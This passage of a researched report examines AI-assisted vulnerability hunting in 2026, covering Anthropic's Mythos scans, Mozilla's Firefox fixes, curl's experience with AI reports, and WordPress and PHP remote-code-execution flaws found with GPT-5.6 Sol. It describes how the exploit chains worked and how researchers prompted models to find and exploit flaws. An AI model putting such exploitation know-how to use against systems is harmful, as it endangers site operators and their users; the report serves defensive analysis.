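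Anthropic spread these runs across different files, whereas Heelan's 100 runs of o3 were repeated attempts at the same task. Most of Anthropic's runs therefore covered other code and had little chance of finding this particular bug.

Anthropic has not published the cost of searching all 1,000 projects. If each had cost as much as OpenBSD, the total would be $20 million, but an operating system is much larger than most projects, so the real figure is probably far lower. The published costs also exclude the work of the people who checked the findings and wrote the fixes. A high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

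### From candidates to fixes

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (only those Claude rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (of those 1,752) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Public identifiers | 88 flaws with a CVE or GitHub advisory | 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories |

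The May figures of 1,587 confirmed flaws and 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers describe mostly different flaws. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports directly to maintainers, at their request, without further assessment, so at most 467 could have come from the confirmed group. Most of the confirmed flaws had therefore not yet reached maintainers.

The backlog had grown by November. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through that route. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates of known bugs, but many were real flaws that Anthropic says it has not reported because its capacity is limited.

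Another figure from May, "more than ten thousand", covers high- or critical-severity flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own software. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 high or critical. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, mistakenly described the 1,596 open-source reports as part of the ten thousand. Outsiders can check very little of the partners' total because most details are still private.

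The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. In May Anthropic explained that most reports were less than 90 days old, that some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing the fixes, and that maintainers already had too much work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first explanation is weaker now. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those reports, which were more than five months old by November. Some of the rest may have been fixed without an announcement. In August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026).

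### Disputed ratings and mismatched totals

In Anthropic's early figures, outside reviewers who had checked 198 reports by April gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases. The figures published in May were less favourable. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and they agreed with that level for only 1,094, or 62%. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection may be too high, because the reviewers had started with findings that looked especially serious.

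Maintainers were even more sceptical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined findings whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Flaws that maintainers have rated may not be typical, but maintainers usually know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

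Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found more withdrawn or duplicate entries in Anthropic's ledger (247) than fixed ones (202), and questioned whether more than 90% of the findings could be true positives. The counts don't justify that doubt, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn if the flaw was already known or if someone edits the details, and it deliberately includes duplicates in its true-positive rate.

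It is harder to explain why Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger did. Garrity suspected that the company had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it properly, but offered no direct evidence.

Some of Anthropic's effort duplicated earlier work. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, AISLE had found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

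Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for asking readers to trust it without details. Much of the secrecy is normal for unpatched flaws, and Anthropic has since published more. But a count of candidate vulnerabilities is weak evidence of how many real ones exist when nobody outside the company can inspect the candidates.

### Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws and three CVEs

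On 21 April Mozilla announced that it had found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos and fixed them in Firefox 150. Its chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026)). Readers who looked for 271 new CVEs could not find them.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation groups bugs found by its own staff under shared CVE numbers. Firefox 150 had three such groups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is 45 more than the 271 found with Claude Mythos Preview because the groups also include bugs that staff found by fuzzing, by hand or with other models.

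Mozilla had given Anthropic's earlier finds their own CVEs because they came from outside Mozilla. Counting CVEs would therefore make the January search, which had 22, look more productive than the April search, which had three.

Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs:

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
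| The same search system with other models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

In 2025 Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 flaws a month. Anthropic compared the 271 flaws with the 22 from its earlier search and put the increase at more than tenfold, but the newer model accounts for only part of that. Mozilla had also built a better search system in the meantime, and it credits the system and the models together.

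That system took a lot of human work. Earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had raised too many false alarms. After fixing the bugs that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla's engineers built a harness on top of their fuzzing system. They started with Opus 4.6, watched it work and adjusted the prompts. Then they ran many copies in parallel, each on a file chosen using human judgement and automated signals. Other staff removed duplicates, sorted the results and tested fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

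Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a bug high when a crash shows a dangerous type of memory error, usually without trying to write an exploit, so a high rating does not mean that someone could take over Firefox with that bug alone. Several of the bugs it published let code escape from the browser's sandbox, which would help only an attacker who already controlled the process inside it. When searching for those bugs, Mozilla let the model modify the code in that process to simulate such an attacker.

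The failed attempts were also useful because they suggested that an earlier defense was working. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with shared JavaScript objects, so Mozilla locked those objects by default. According to the logs, Mythos tried many times to tamper with them and failed.

### Two scans of curl

Mythos found much less in curl. Anthropic had offered open-source maintainers access to the model through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg accepted. He never received it, so someone else with access scanned the code for him.

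The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg and curl's security team examined them for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour curl already documented, and the team considered the remaining one an ordinary bug. The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools, but he acknowledged that curl was only one project and that the model might do better on others.

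How the model confirmed its findings may have affected the results. According to the report, it reread the source code, whereas in Anthropic's own searches it ran the program. But running curl might not have helped with the three false positives, because a test can confirm what a function does, but the developers decide whether that behaviour breaks a promise to users.

Curl was also an unusually hard target after the earlier AI scans. AISLE told SecurityWeek that the remaining bugs were in old protocols and rarely used combinations of features.

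In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that scans open-source projects automatically. Anthropic has apparently not said which model the service uses. On 5 November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with one rated medium severity and the rest low. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers found that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three did not describe bugs, and one was completely wrong. The patch suggested for that last report would have introduced the flaw it was supposed to fix.

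The service found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Anthropic's true-positive rate, which also counts real bugs that maintainers won't fix, is more like the first measure. Curl had also decided to classify fewer minor issues as vulnerabilities. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

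### Small models and isolated code

AISLE raised a different objection to the claims about Mythos. It gave small, openly available models the relevant code for some of the bugs Anthropic had showcased, and found that the models could recognise the bugs. If cheap models can do this, Mythos may be less exceptional than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

However, recognising a bug in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole project, because someone has already chosen the right file and removed nearly all the harmless code. They may also have included a distant function needed to understand the bug. In Heelan's test, o3's success rate dropped sharply when he gave it more code.

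False alarms are another difficulty. A model that flags 90% of faulty functions but also 10% of sound ones would look excellent when tested on an extract known to contain a bug. In a project with 5,000 functions, one of them faulty, it would probably flag the faulty one along with about 500 others. Someone would still have to find the real bug among them, and a test that uses only extracts doesn't measure that work.

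Anthropic's method also narrows the search by assigning each copy of the model one file. But it tries many files without knowing which contain a bug, and the model has to prove each bug it finds. A company could build a similar system around a cheaper model, but its results would depend on how well that model rejected false leads and proved real bugs.

AISLE's record with OpenSSL supports its argument better than the small-model tests do. Its system found 12 flaws in the heavily tested library months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Mozilla's experience also supports the argument, since its engineers found many serious flaws with the publicly available Opus 4.6. Anthropic accepts that public models can already find many vulnerabilities, but maintains that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

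Mozilla's experience also supports part of Anthropic's case. When Mozilla's engineers switched to a stronger model in the same system, the system got better at finding possible bugs, proving them and explaining their impact. A fair test of AISLE's claim would give large and small models the same whole projects and the same budget, then count confirmed flaws and false alarms. Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects comes close, but it compared only Claude models.

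## The WordPress and PHP flaws of 2026

Anthropic spread its searches over more than 1,000 projects, but the two best-known finds of the following months came from specialists who each concentrated on one piece of software that much of the web depends on. In July a researcher announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found a way to take over standard WordPress sites. In October the developers of PHP, the programming language behind WordPress, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that many headlines credited to AI. PHP's developers had suspected one of those flaws since 2024, so the credit for it is much harder to assign.

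### Ten hours and $25 on WordPress

Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) credits the WordPress discovery to Adam Kues of Assetnote, part of the security company Searchlight Cyber. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) says he adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published after Sol solved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The prompt allowed up to four agents at a time, instructed them to begin with different approaches and check each other's findings, and set a minimum of six hours.

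Kues gave the model WordPress's source code without its change history. He told it, as though it were a fact, that the code contained a flaw that would let an outsider take over a typical site. Heelan, by contrast, had urged o3 to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

Sol reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a website's database queries. Kues doubted it, so he set up a standard WordPress site and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address. Sol did so in a couple of minutes. Kues then asked whether the flaw could lead to remote code execution, and about four hours later Sol had found a way.

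The attack combines two flaws. WordPress accepts requests in batches, checks them all and then carries them out, but a malformed request could misalign the two steps, so that some requests escaped the right checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* lists this flaw, CVE-2026-63030, at 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The second flaw, an SQL injection (CVE-2026-60137), scores only 5.9, presumably because the normal checks would have stopped outsiders from reaching it. The batch flaw affects only versions 6.9 and 7.0, so it was probably a recent mistake. WordPress released patches on 17 July and forced affected sites to update automatically. Wordfence called it the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress's core code in nearly a decade.

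The search took just over ten hours and used about $25 of a $200 subscription. These figures don't include the day Kues then spent working out what the model had done and writing a report. They may also leave out earlier attempts, since Kues described the prompt as the one he "landed on" and did not say whether he had tried other versions or targets. *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, subtitled "You can outsource the hacking, but not the understanding", is by Calif, which reproduced the attack before others published working code.

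### When PHP runs out of memory

A web server running PHP has worker processes that each handle one request after another. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reaches the limit, PHP stops it with a fatal error, cleans up, and lets the worker take the next request.

The trouble starts if PHP stops partway through a task. In a simplified example, PHP creates a record of an uploaded file but runs out of memory before it can fill in the address of the file's name. The record may then look complete but contain a meaningless address, and later code that uses the record will read or write the wrong memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes CVE-2026-109618 in roughly these terms.

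In the related flaw, CVE-2026-109619, PHP keeps an address that belonged to the previous request after a fatal error. PHP may still use that address when the same worker handles another request, causing a use-after-free that crosses from one visitor's request to another's.

How easily an attacker can trigger CVE-2026-109618 depends on how the server runs PHP. When the Apache web server runs it through the mod_php module, an attacker without an account could trigger the flaw before any of the website's own code ran, and researchers achieved remote code execution with default settings. On servers that use PHP-FPM instead, the confirmed attacks went through the website's code.

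*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) is the account from Wiz, a security company owned by Google. It describes four exploitable bugs under the two CVE numbers, with severity scores of up to 9.2. At least one affects nearly every version of PHP back to 5.4. One of the four lets an attacker read the memory of a PHP worker process, which may contain passwords and keys from other people's requests.

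### Twenty-two years of warnings

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Stefan Esser discovers a remotely exploitable flaw involving PHP's memory limit |
| 2020 | A user reports that long variables can exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind |
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the out-of-memory problem |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 1 August | Calif finds its first version of the flaw |
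| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz sends its report |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches |

According to Calif's *php2shell*, Esser considered the 2004 flaw so dangerous that he kept his exploit private, and two companies that sold exploits wrote their own. People had therefore attacked PHP through its memory limit long before AI could help, although they used a different flaw in a much older version.

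The 2024 suspicion came out of the firm Quarkslab's security audit of PHP, the first external one in years. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer working for the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of PHP's development, noticed that running out of memory could leave bad data behind. PHP's developers thought an attack might be possible but could not find one.

Greig (2026) wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials then "took no action". The PHP Foundation, which called the delay "a structural failure", said the security team developed several competing fixes, each with a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing programs or given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others required changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted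 for months. Because nobody knew of a working attack, bugs with a clearer impact took priority.

All of this concerns CVE-2026-109618. The foundation did not report any earlier suspicion of CVE-2026-109619.

### The six questions applied to PHP

1. **Who chose the target?** People did. OpenAI had invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, and Calif chose PHP because so many websites depend on it. Its staff already knew the code from the *MAD Bugs* series.

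2. **What hint did the AI have?** It had a good one. Calif attributes the discovery to "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings", and it calls Esser "our very own", so the discoverer of the 2004 flaw was on hand. Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI. The PHP Foundation had itself arranged a scan with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, and its account does not mention this flaw among the results. If Mythos did miss it, Calif's questions may have mattered as much as its choice of model. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Wiz began with a similar hint.

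3. **How many runs and candidates were there?** None of the finders gave a number. Calif needed only a few days to find its first version of the flaw, then kept looking and found two better ones that led to reliable exploits.

4. **Who separated true from false?** The finders tested their own attacks, and PHP's security team checked the reports with AI tools and memory-error detectors. A person made every decision, in a period when the team also dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports.

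5. **Who proved the impact and wrote the report?** OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with identifying a critical flaw "using GPT-5.6 Sol", and Calif's researcher Ryan A. reported it. The clearest account of the AI's contribution comes from Tzadik and colleagues. Their exploits had to combine several flaws and match how each target arranged its memory, which took repeated testing and debugging. With AI models, they could adapt a working exploit to several applications in hours. Calif didn't say how its staff and the model divided the work, although it had done so for its earlier PHP find.

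6. **How serious, reachable and new were the flaws?** They were serious, and attackers could reach at least one of them on servers with default settings. CVE-2026-109618 was only partly new, since PHP's own developers already suspected its cause.

### Ten weeks of repair

Calif's report settled the argument about priorities. From 11 August, everyone who worked on security at the foundation put the fix first, and several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends. The patches took 71 days, compared with Anthropic's average of two weeks for a serious flaw found by Mythos. The faulty code was in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses, so the drawbacks that had divided the team in 2024 still applied. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz helped check the patches, but the foundation stresses that people worked on every one.

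Meanwhile, companies such as Cloudflare, Microsoft and Amazon prepared filters to protect customers who couldn't update immediately. That was sensible, but it meant many organisations knew about the flaws before the public did.

The secret got out on 20 October, when the two CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC and an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News posted some details, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack and deleted it, but copies were already circulating. Early the next day, according to the foundation, the software distributor Chainguard broke the embargo by releasing packages containing the fix, which attackers could study. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

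PHP released its patches later on 21 October. Greig reports that this was a day earlier than planned, but Poireault gives 21 October as the original date. The University of Vienna and public bodies in France were among those that took websites offline until they could update. The patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

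### Attacks and follow-up fixes

Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. The target was one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks. Amazon could not tell how the attacker, who used a commercial anonymity service, had learned about the flaws. The attacker may have heard from someone covered by the embargo or found the flaws independently.

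InfoQ's headline, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), goes slightly beyond this evidence, because it is unclear whether the early attempts would have worked on a real website. OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. Amazon's report is consistent with that, since Calif made its first find 11 weeks before the attempt, but attackers could have used the flaws earlier without anyone noticing.

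After the patches came out, Cloudflare's count of attempts rose from tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes to millions. Few seem to have succeeded at first. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts on its sensors and only two successes, both by the same attacker that morning. Many of the sensors may not have been vulnerable, but the low success rate also fits Wiz's observation that each target needs its own adjustments. Attackers soon compromised 24 firewalls, according to Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026), which attributed the attacks to hackers linked to China.

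Two days after the October patches were released, another PHP flaw that they did not fix, CVE-2026-115560, became public (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). It was apparently the one for which the foundation declined to make an emergency release, because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

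On 19 November PHP fixed 17 flaws, seven of them critical, by the count in Seyfferth's *PHP schließt sieben kritische Sicherheitslücken* (2026). One of the seven resulted from an incomplete October fix, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Ordinary websites were in less danger this time. Taylor's *PHP 19 November 2026 Security Releases* (2026) advised everyone to update but said that default WordPress and Joomla sites were not exposed to the critical flaws. Wiz had warned in October that PHP probably contained more variants of the same problem.

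### Did AI find the PHP flaws?

Jacobson's *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (2026) credited a single model. The headline on Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) was "AI found two critical flaws in 70% of websites". The 70% is PHP's share of the websites whose programming language the survey firm W3Techs could identify. It isn't the share that an attacker could have taken over, which also depends on the version and the server.

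The word "found" is a bigger problem. According to the foundation, Calif reported an attack with "the same root cause" as the problem its developer had noticed in 2024. So for CVE-2026-109618, researchers using AI confirmed an existing suspicion. Wiz's headline included "AI uncovers", but its summary is closer to the foundation's version, crediting AI models with "turning a longstanding flaw into an exploit". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* came closest, with a headline about AI-assisted researchers who turned a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks. However, the bug is much older than two years, which is only how long people had suspected it.

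Still, PHP's developers had lacked that proof. They knew the code well and had a theory, but in two years they had not found a way to attack it. Then three groups using AI reported working attacks or the same root cause within two weeks of each other. Esser's earlier work can explain Calif's success, but not necessarily the other two groups' results. AI probably made the proof much easier to produce, and without AI the fix might have stayed stalled.

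"AI found it" may be a fairer description of CVE-2026-109619, a flaw nobody is known to have suspected. But the finders don't explain in their accounts how a model came across it, so the evidence for crediting AI is mainly their general statements about using it.

### A reporter with two free models

Kues and Calif's researchers were already experts, but Greg Otto, a journalist at the security news site CyberScoop, had no coding experience. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding, testing and reporting a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free AI models. The plugin, WPIDE, lets administrators edit files and run code from their WordPress dashboard, and more than 40,000 sites use it.

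The flaw, CVE-2026-124251, is a cross-site request forgery. If a logged-in administrator visits a malicious page, that page can make their browser send commands to WordPress. The browser includes the login automatically, so the commands look genuine. WordPress plugins normally guard against this with a nonce, a token that helps show that a request came from the intended page. CyberScoop calls the flaw critical, although an attacker still has to trick an administrator into visiting the page.

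Otto had "no coding experience" but had help from Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, starting with the choice of target. The AI recommended software complex enough to hide mistakes but less closely studied than a Linux system, and suggested plugins that manage files. Otto agreed, knowing from covering the industry that attackers had exploited similar software on a large scale. The AI then gave step-by-step directions, including which label to search for in the code, and explained nonces along the way. At first, Otto followed the directions without understanding the terms.

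Otto could not have judged the result alone with much confidence. Patchstack, a company that collects reports of WordPress flaws, confirmed Otto's within 24 hours of receiving it. That outside check distinguishes Otto's report from the many plausible but false ones that beginners can now produce with the same tools.

Otto concluded that for many kinds of bugs "the barrier for discovery has disappeared". That is believable for a flaw like this one. The mistake follows a well-known pattern, and a model can look for it by checking how each of the plugin's commands verifies requests. A tester can then try the attack in an ordinary browser. But one success can't establish how often a beginner would succeed, and a reporter who found nothing in six hours would have had less reason to write about it.

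There was no such checklist for PHP. Each line involved in CVE-2026-109618 could work correctly until memory ran out at one particular point, and the damage might appear only later, in a different part of the program. To prove the flaw was dangerous, a researcher had to control when the failure happened and what was in memory afterwards. PHP had also been through a professional audit and several AI-assisted searches. Developers usually fix a flaw like Otto's by adding the missing check, but PHP's developers had been unable for months to agree on a fix that wouldn't break other people's software.

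## How open-source maintainers responded to AI reports, 2024 to 2026

Like PHP's security team, other open-source projects had to sort through reports that led to no new fix. They had faced this problem since late 2023, when people began sending them reports of flaws that language models had made up. In 2026 the reports became far more accurate and far more frequent, and maintainers' difficulty shifted from rejecting false reports to keeping up with real ones. The data-transfer program curl has an unusually full public record of this change because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures.

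### Minutes to send, hours to reject

Anyone can ask a model for a security flaw to report "at almost zero cost", as Stenberg put it in his slides for a conference talk in early 2026. Rejecting the report takes much more work, because a maintainer who receives a claim of a memory overflow has to read the code and work out whether any input could cause it. This can take hours if the report is detailed and plausible, though a badly written one is easy to dismiss. Maintainers also have to put security reports ahead of nearly all their other work.

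In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) reported in July 2025 that curl was receiving about two security reports a week and that about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Three or four people worked on each report, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours.

Suppose three people spend an hour each on every report. Two reports a week then take six hours. If 5% of reports describe a real vulnerability, the team finds one in every 20 reports, or one every ten weeks, after 60 hours of work. It spends 57 of those hours on the other 19 reports, although a few may describe ordinary bugs worth fixing. With Stenberg's lowest and highest figures, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours per vulnerability.

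If a sender spends five minutes prompting a model and pasting in its answer, the maintainers spend 36 times as long on the report. Most of curl's security team also had other jobs. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but he said some colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and a single bad report could use up all of that time.

### The first invented flaws

By January 2024, curl had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities. Another 77 were useful in other ways, typically because they described ordinary bugs. The remaining two-thirds were worthless but had rarely taken long to reject.

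*The I in LLM stands for intelligence* describes two newer reports that worried Stenberg. The first arrived in autumn 2023, the day before curl was due to disclose a serious flaw. The sender warned that details of the flaw had already leaked, but they had not, and the report mixed up facts about older flaws. Stenberg closed it quickly because the sender mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

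The second report, from 28 December 2023, was titled "Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling". It was tidy, included a proposed fix and came from someone with a decent reputation on HackerOne, the platform where curl took reports. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and could not find the overflow. He asked the sender where it was, got several more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a model had written the replies but could not prove it.

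Even then, Stenberg expected that people would eventually build AI tools that found real flaws. He thought the results would be much better if a person checked them before sending them.

### From bans to the end of the bounty

In May 2025 Stenberg announced, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that everyone reporting a flaw to curl would have to say whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect follow-up questions to prove they understood the report, and the project would immediately ban anyone who sent what it judged to be AI slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed," he wrote, comparing the reports to an attack that floods a website with traffic. He said curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. The project also published guidelines on using AI, which he discussed that month in Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025).

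Bans had little effect because people could open new accounts. By July, about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop. The share of valid reports had fallen from 15% to 5%, and removing the slop would have raised it only to about 6%, so the other reports had become worse too. Stenberg called some of these "human slop", though he suspected that AI had helped with many of them as well.

He considered charging a fee that senders would get back if their report was good, but thought it would be hostile in a project that tried to welcome everyone. The other obvious option was to end the bounty, which had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities since 2019, or about $1,100 each. Ending it might drive away skilled researchers, and it might not stop the slop, since many senders seemed to believe they were helping.

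Two months later, curl's developers welcomed Joshua Rogers's long lists of AI findings, so they evidently objected to careless reports, not to AI itself. But the careless reports kept coming. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that payments would stop on 31 January and called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

At the same time, the project moved its security reports to GitHub, which hosts its code. Stenberg (2026) describes the move as a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. The team wanted a system where it could discuss reports privately, publish every report once it was closed, and label and count the slop.

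### Better reports, and many more of them

When curl reopened on HackerOne in March 2026, the slop had almost disappeared. In April Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024. Many others described real bugs that did not affect security. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by late May curl was getting more than one a day.

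The earlier calculation shows how this changed the workload. Its 2026 figures assume seven reports a week, the number in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, and the same three hours per report.

| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 7 |
| Share that are vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Hours of checking a week | 6 | 21 |
| Vulnerabilities confirmed | One every ten weeks | About one a week |
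| Hours of checking per vulnerability | 60 | 20 |

Finding each real vulnerability took a third as much checking, but the team's total checking more than tripled. The table also leaves out the work that follows each confirmed vulnerability, when someone has to write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, write an advisory and discuss all of it with the sender. That work grew about tenfold.

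The end of the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement in reports. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. Those projects probably did not all cancel a bounty that winter, so better AI tools are the more likely explanation.

The kernel's security team had a similar experience on a larger scale. Willy Tarreau, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), said the team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. Since the start of 2026 the team had received five to ten a day, at least ten times the original rate. Most of these reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

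It also began to receive duplicate reports every day from different people who had found the same bug, apparently with similar tools. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in May the kernel's founder, Linus Torvalds, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of these duplicates. Private lists make the problem worse, because senders can't see what others have already reported. In August the OpenSSL team told Poireault that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

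An accurate report can still describe an unimportant bug. In July a vulnerability coordinator wrote in a message archived by Openwall that "the hallucinations are fading" and the bugs were real, but that attackers were unlikely to exploit most of them. TechSpot (2026) reports that most of the kernel's catalogued flaws are minor or affect obsolete code. Maintainers responded in part by deleting some of that code, including a batch of old drivers and all of the kernel's support for ISDN, an early digital telephone system.

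Some projects still receive many bad reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, roughly seven for every CVE, according to the PHP Foundation. Some of the duplicates presumably described real flaws, so the number of false reports was lower, but the team still had to read them all. In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

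### A month without reports

By May, Stenberg was spending most of his days on security reports. Halfway through one release cycle, curl had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. His wife had begun to worry about his hours, and he was worried about his colleagues.

In June Stenberg announced that curl would not accept any vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Someone had warned the project that this would break the CVE Program's 72-hour rule, but Stenberg was content to let the program's higher body step in in an emergency.

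No emergency occurred during the pause. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, wrote that the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on features they had neglected. No company bought a support contract to keep its access. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, though few of them may have known about the pause.

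The curl team had feared a flood of saved-up reports when it reopened in August. The first arrived within half an hour, but only seven came that week, one of which described a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. A week later the team received a slop report, by then a rare event, and banned the sender, who seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI" (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*).

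The relief had ended by October, when curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in a single release and Stenberg described the main maintainers as close to their limit. From 26 October the project required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, in the same place as ordinary bugs, and kept only high and critical ones private. In recent years the team had quickly judged more than 90% of reports to be below high severity, so the new rule covers the large majority of reports.

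Stenberg did not expect public handling to reduce the work each report takes, but he hoped more people would share it. Outsiders can now challenge a severity rating, improve a patch or spot similar mistakes in nearby code before the release. They can also see what others have reported, which may reduce duplicates. But attackers also learn about minor flaws before users have a fix. Stenberg called this unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it.

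curl has in effect abolished the embargo for these flaws, whereas Google's Project Zero and Anthropic have only shortened theirs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarised Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that secrecy is losing its value because AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If so, faster patches will protect users better than longer embargoes, but patching faster is difficult for a team that can't keep up with its reports.

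### What maintainers ask of senders

Most of the other measures move work back to the person who sends the report.

curl's requirement that reporters say whether they had used AI made sense in 2025, when AI use was a warning sign. By October 2026 the answers were of little use to the team, because all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI in some way.

A **reproducer** is a script or test file that makes the flaw appear. Stenberg asks for one in his guide to writing good reports, because developers need it to confirm the flaw and can later turn it into a permanent test. Requiring one is effective against invented flaws, since a model can't easily produce a working demonstration of a bug that doesn't exist. But AI has made real reproducers easy to write, and a reproducer doesn't show whether a bug matters. About 43% of the reports curl received in 2026, before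 Anthropic's bulk scan in November, described a bug that was not a vulnerability.

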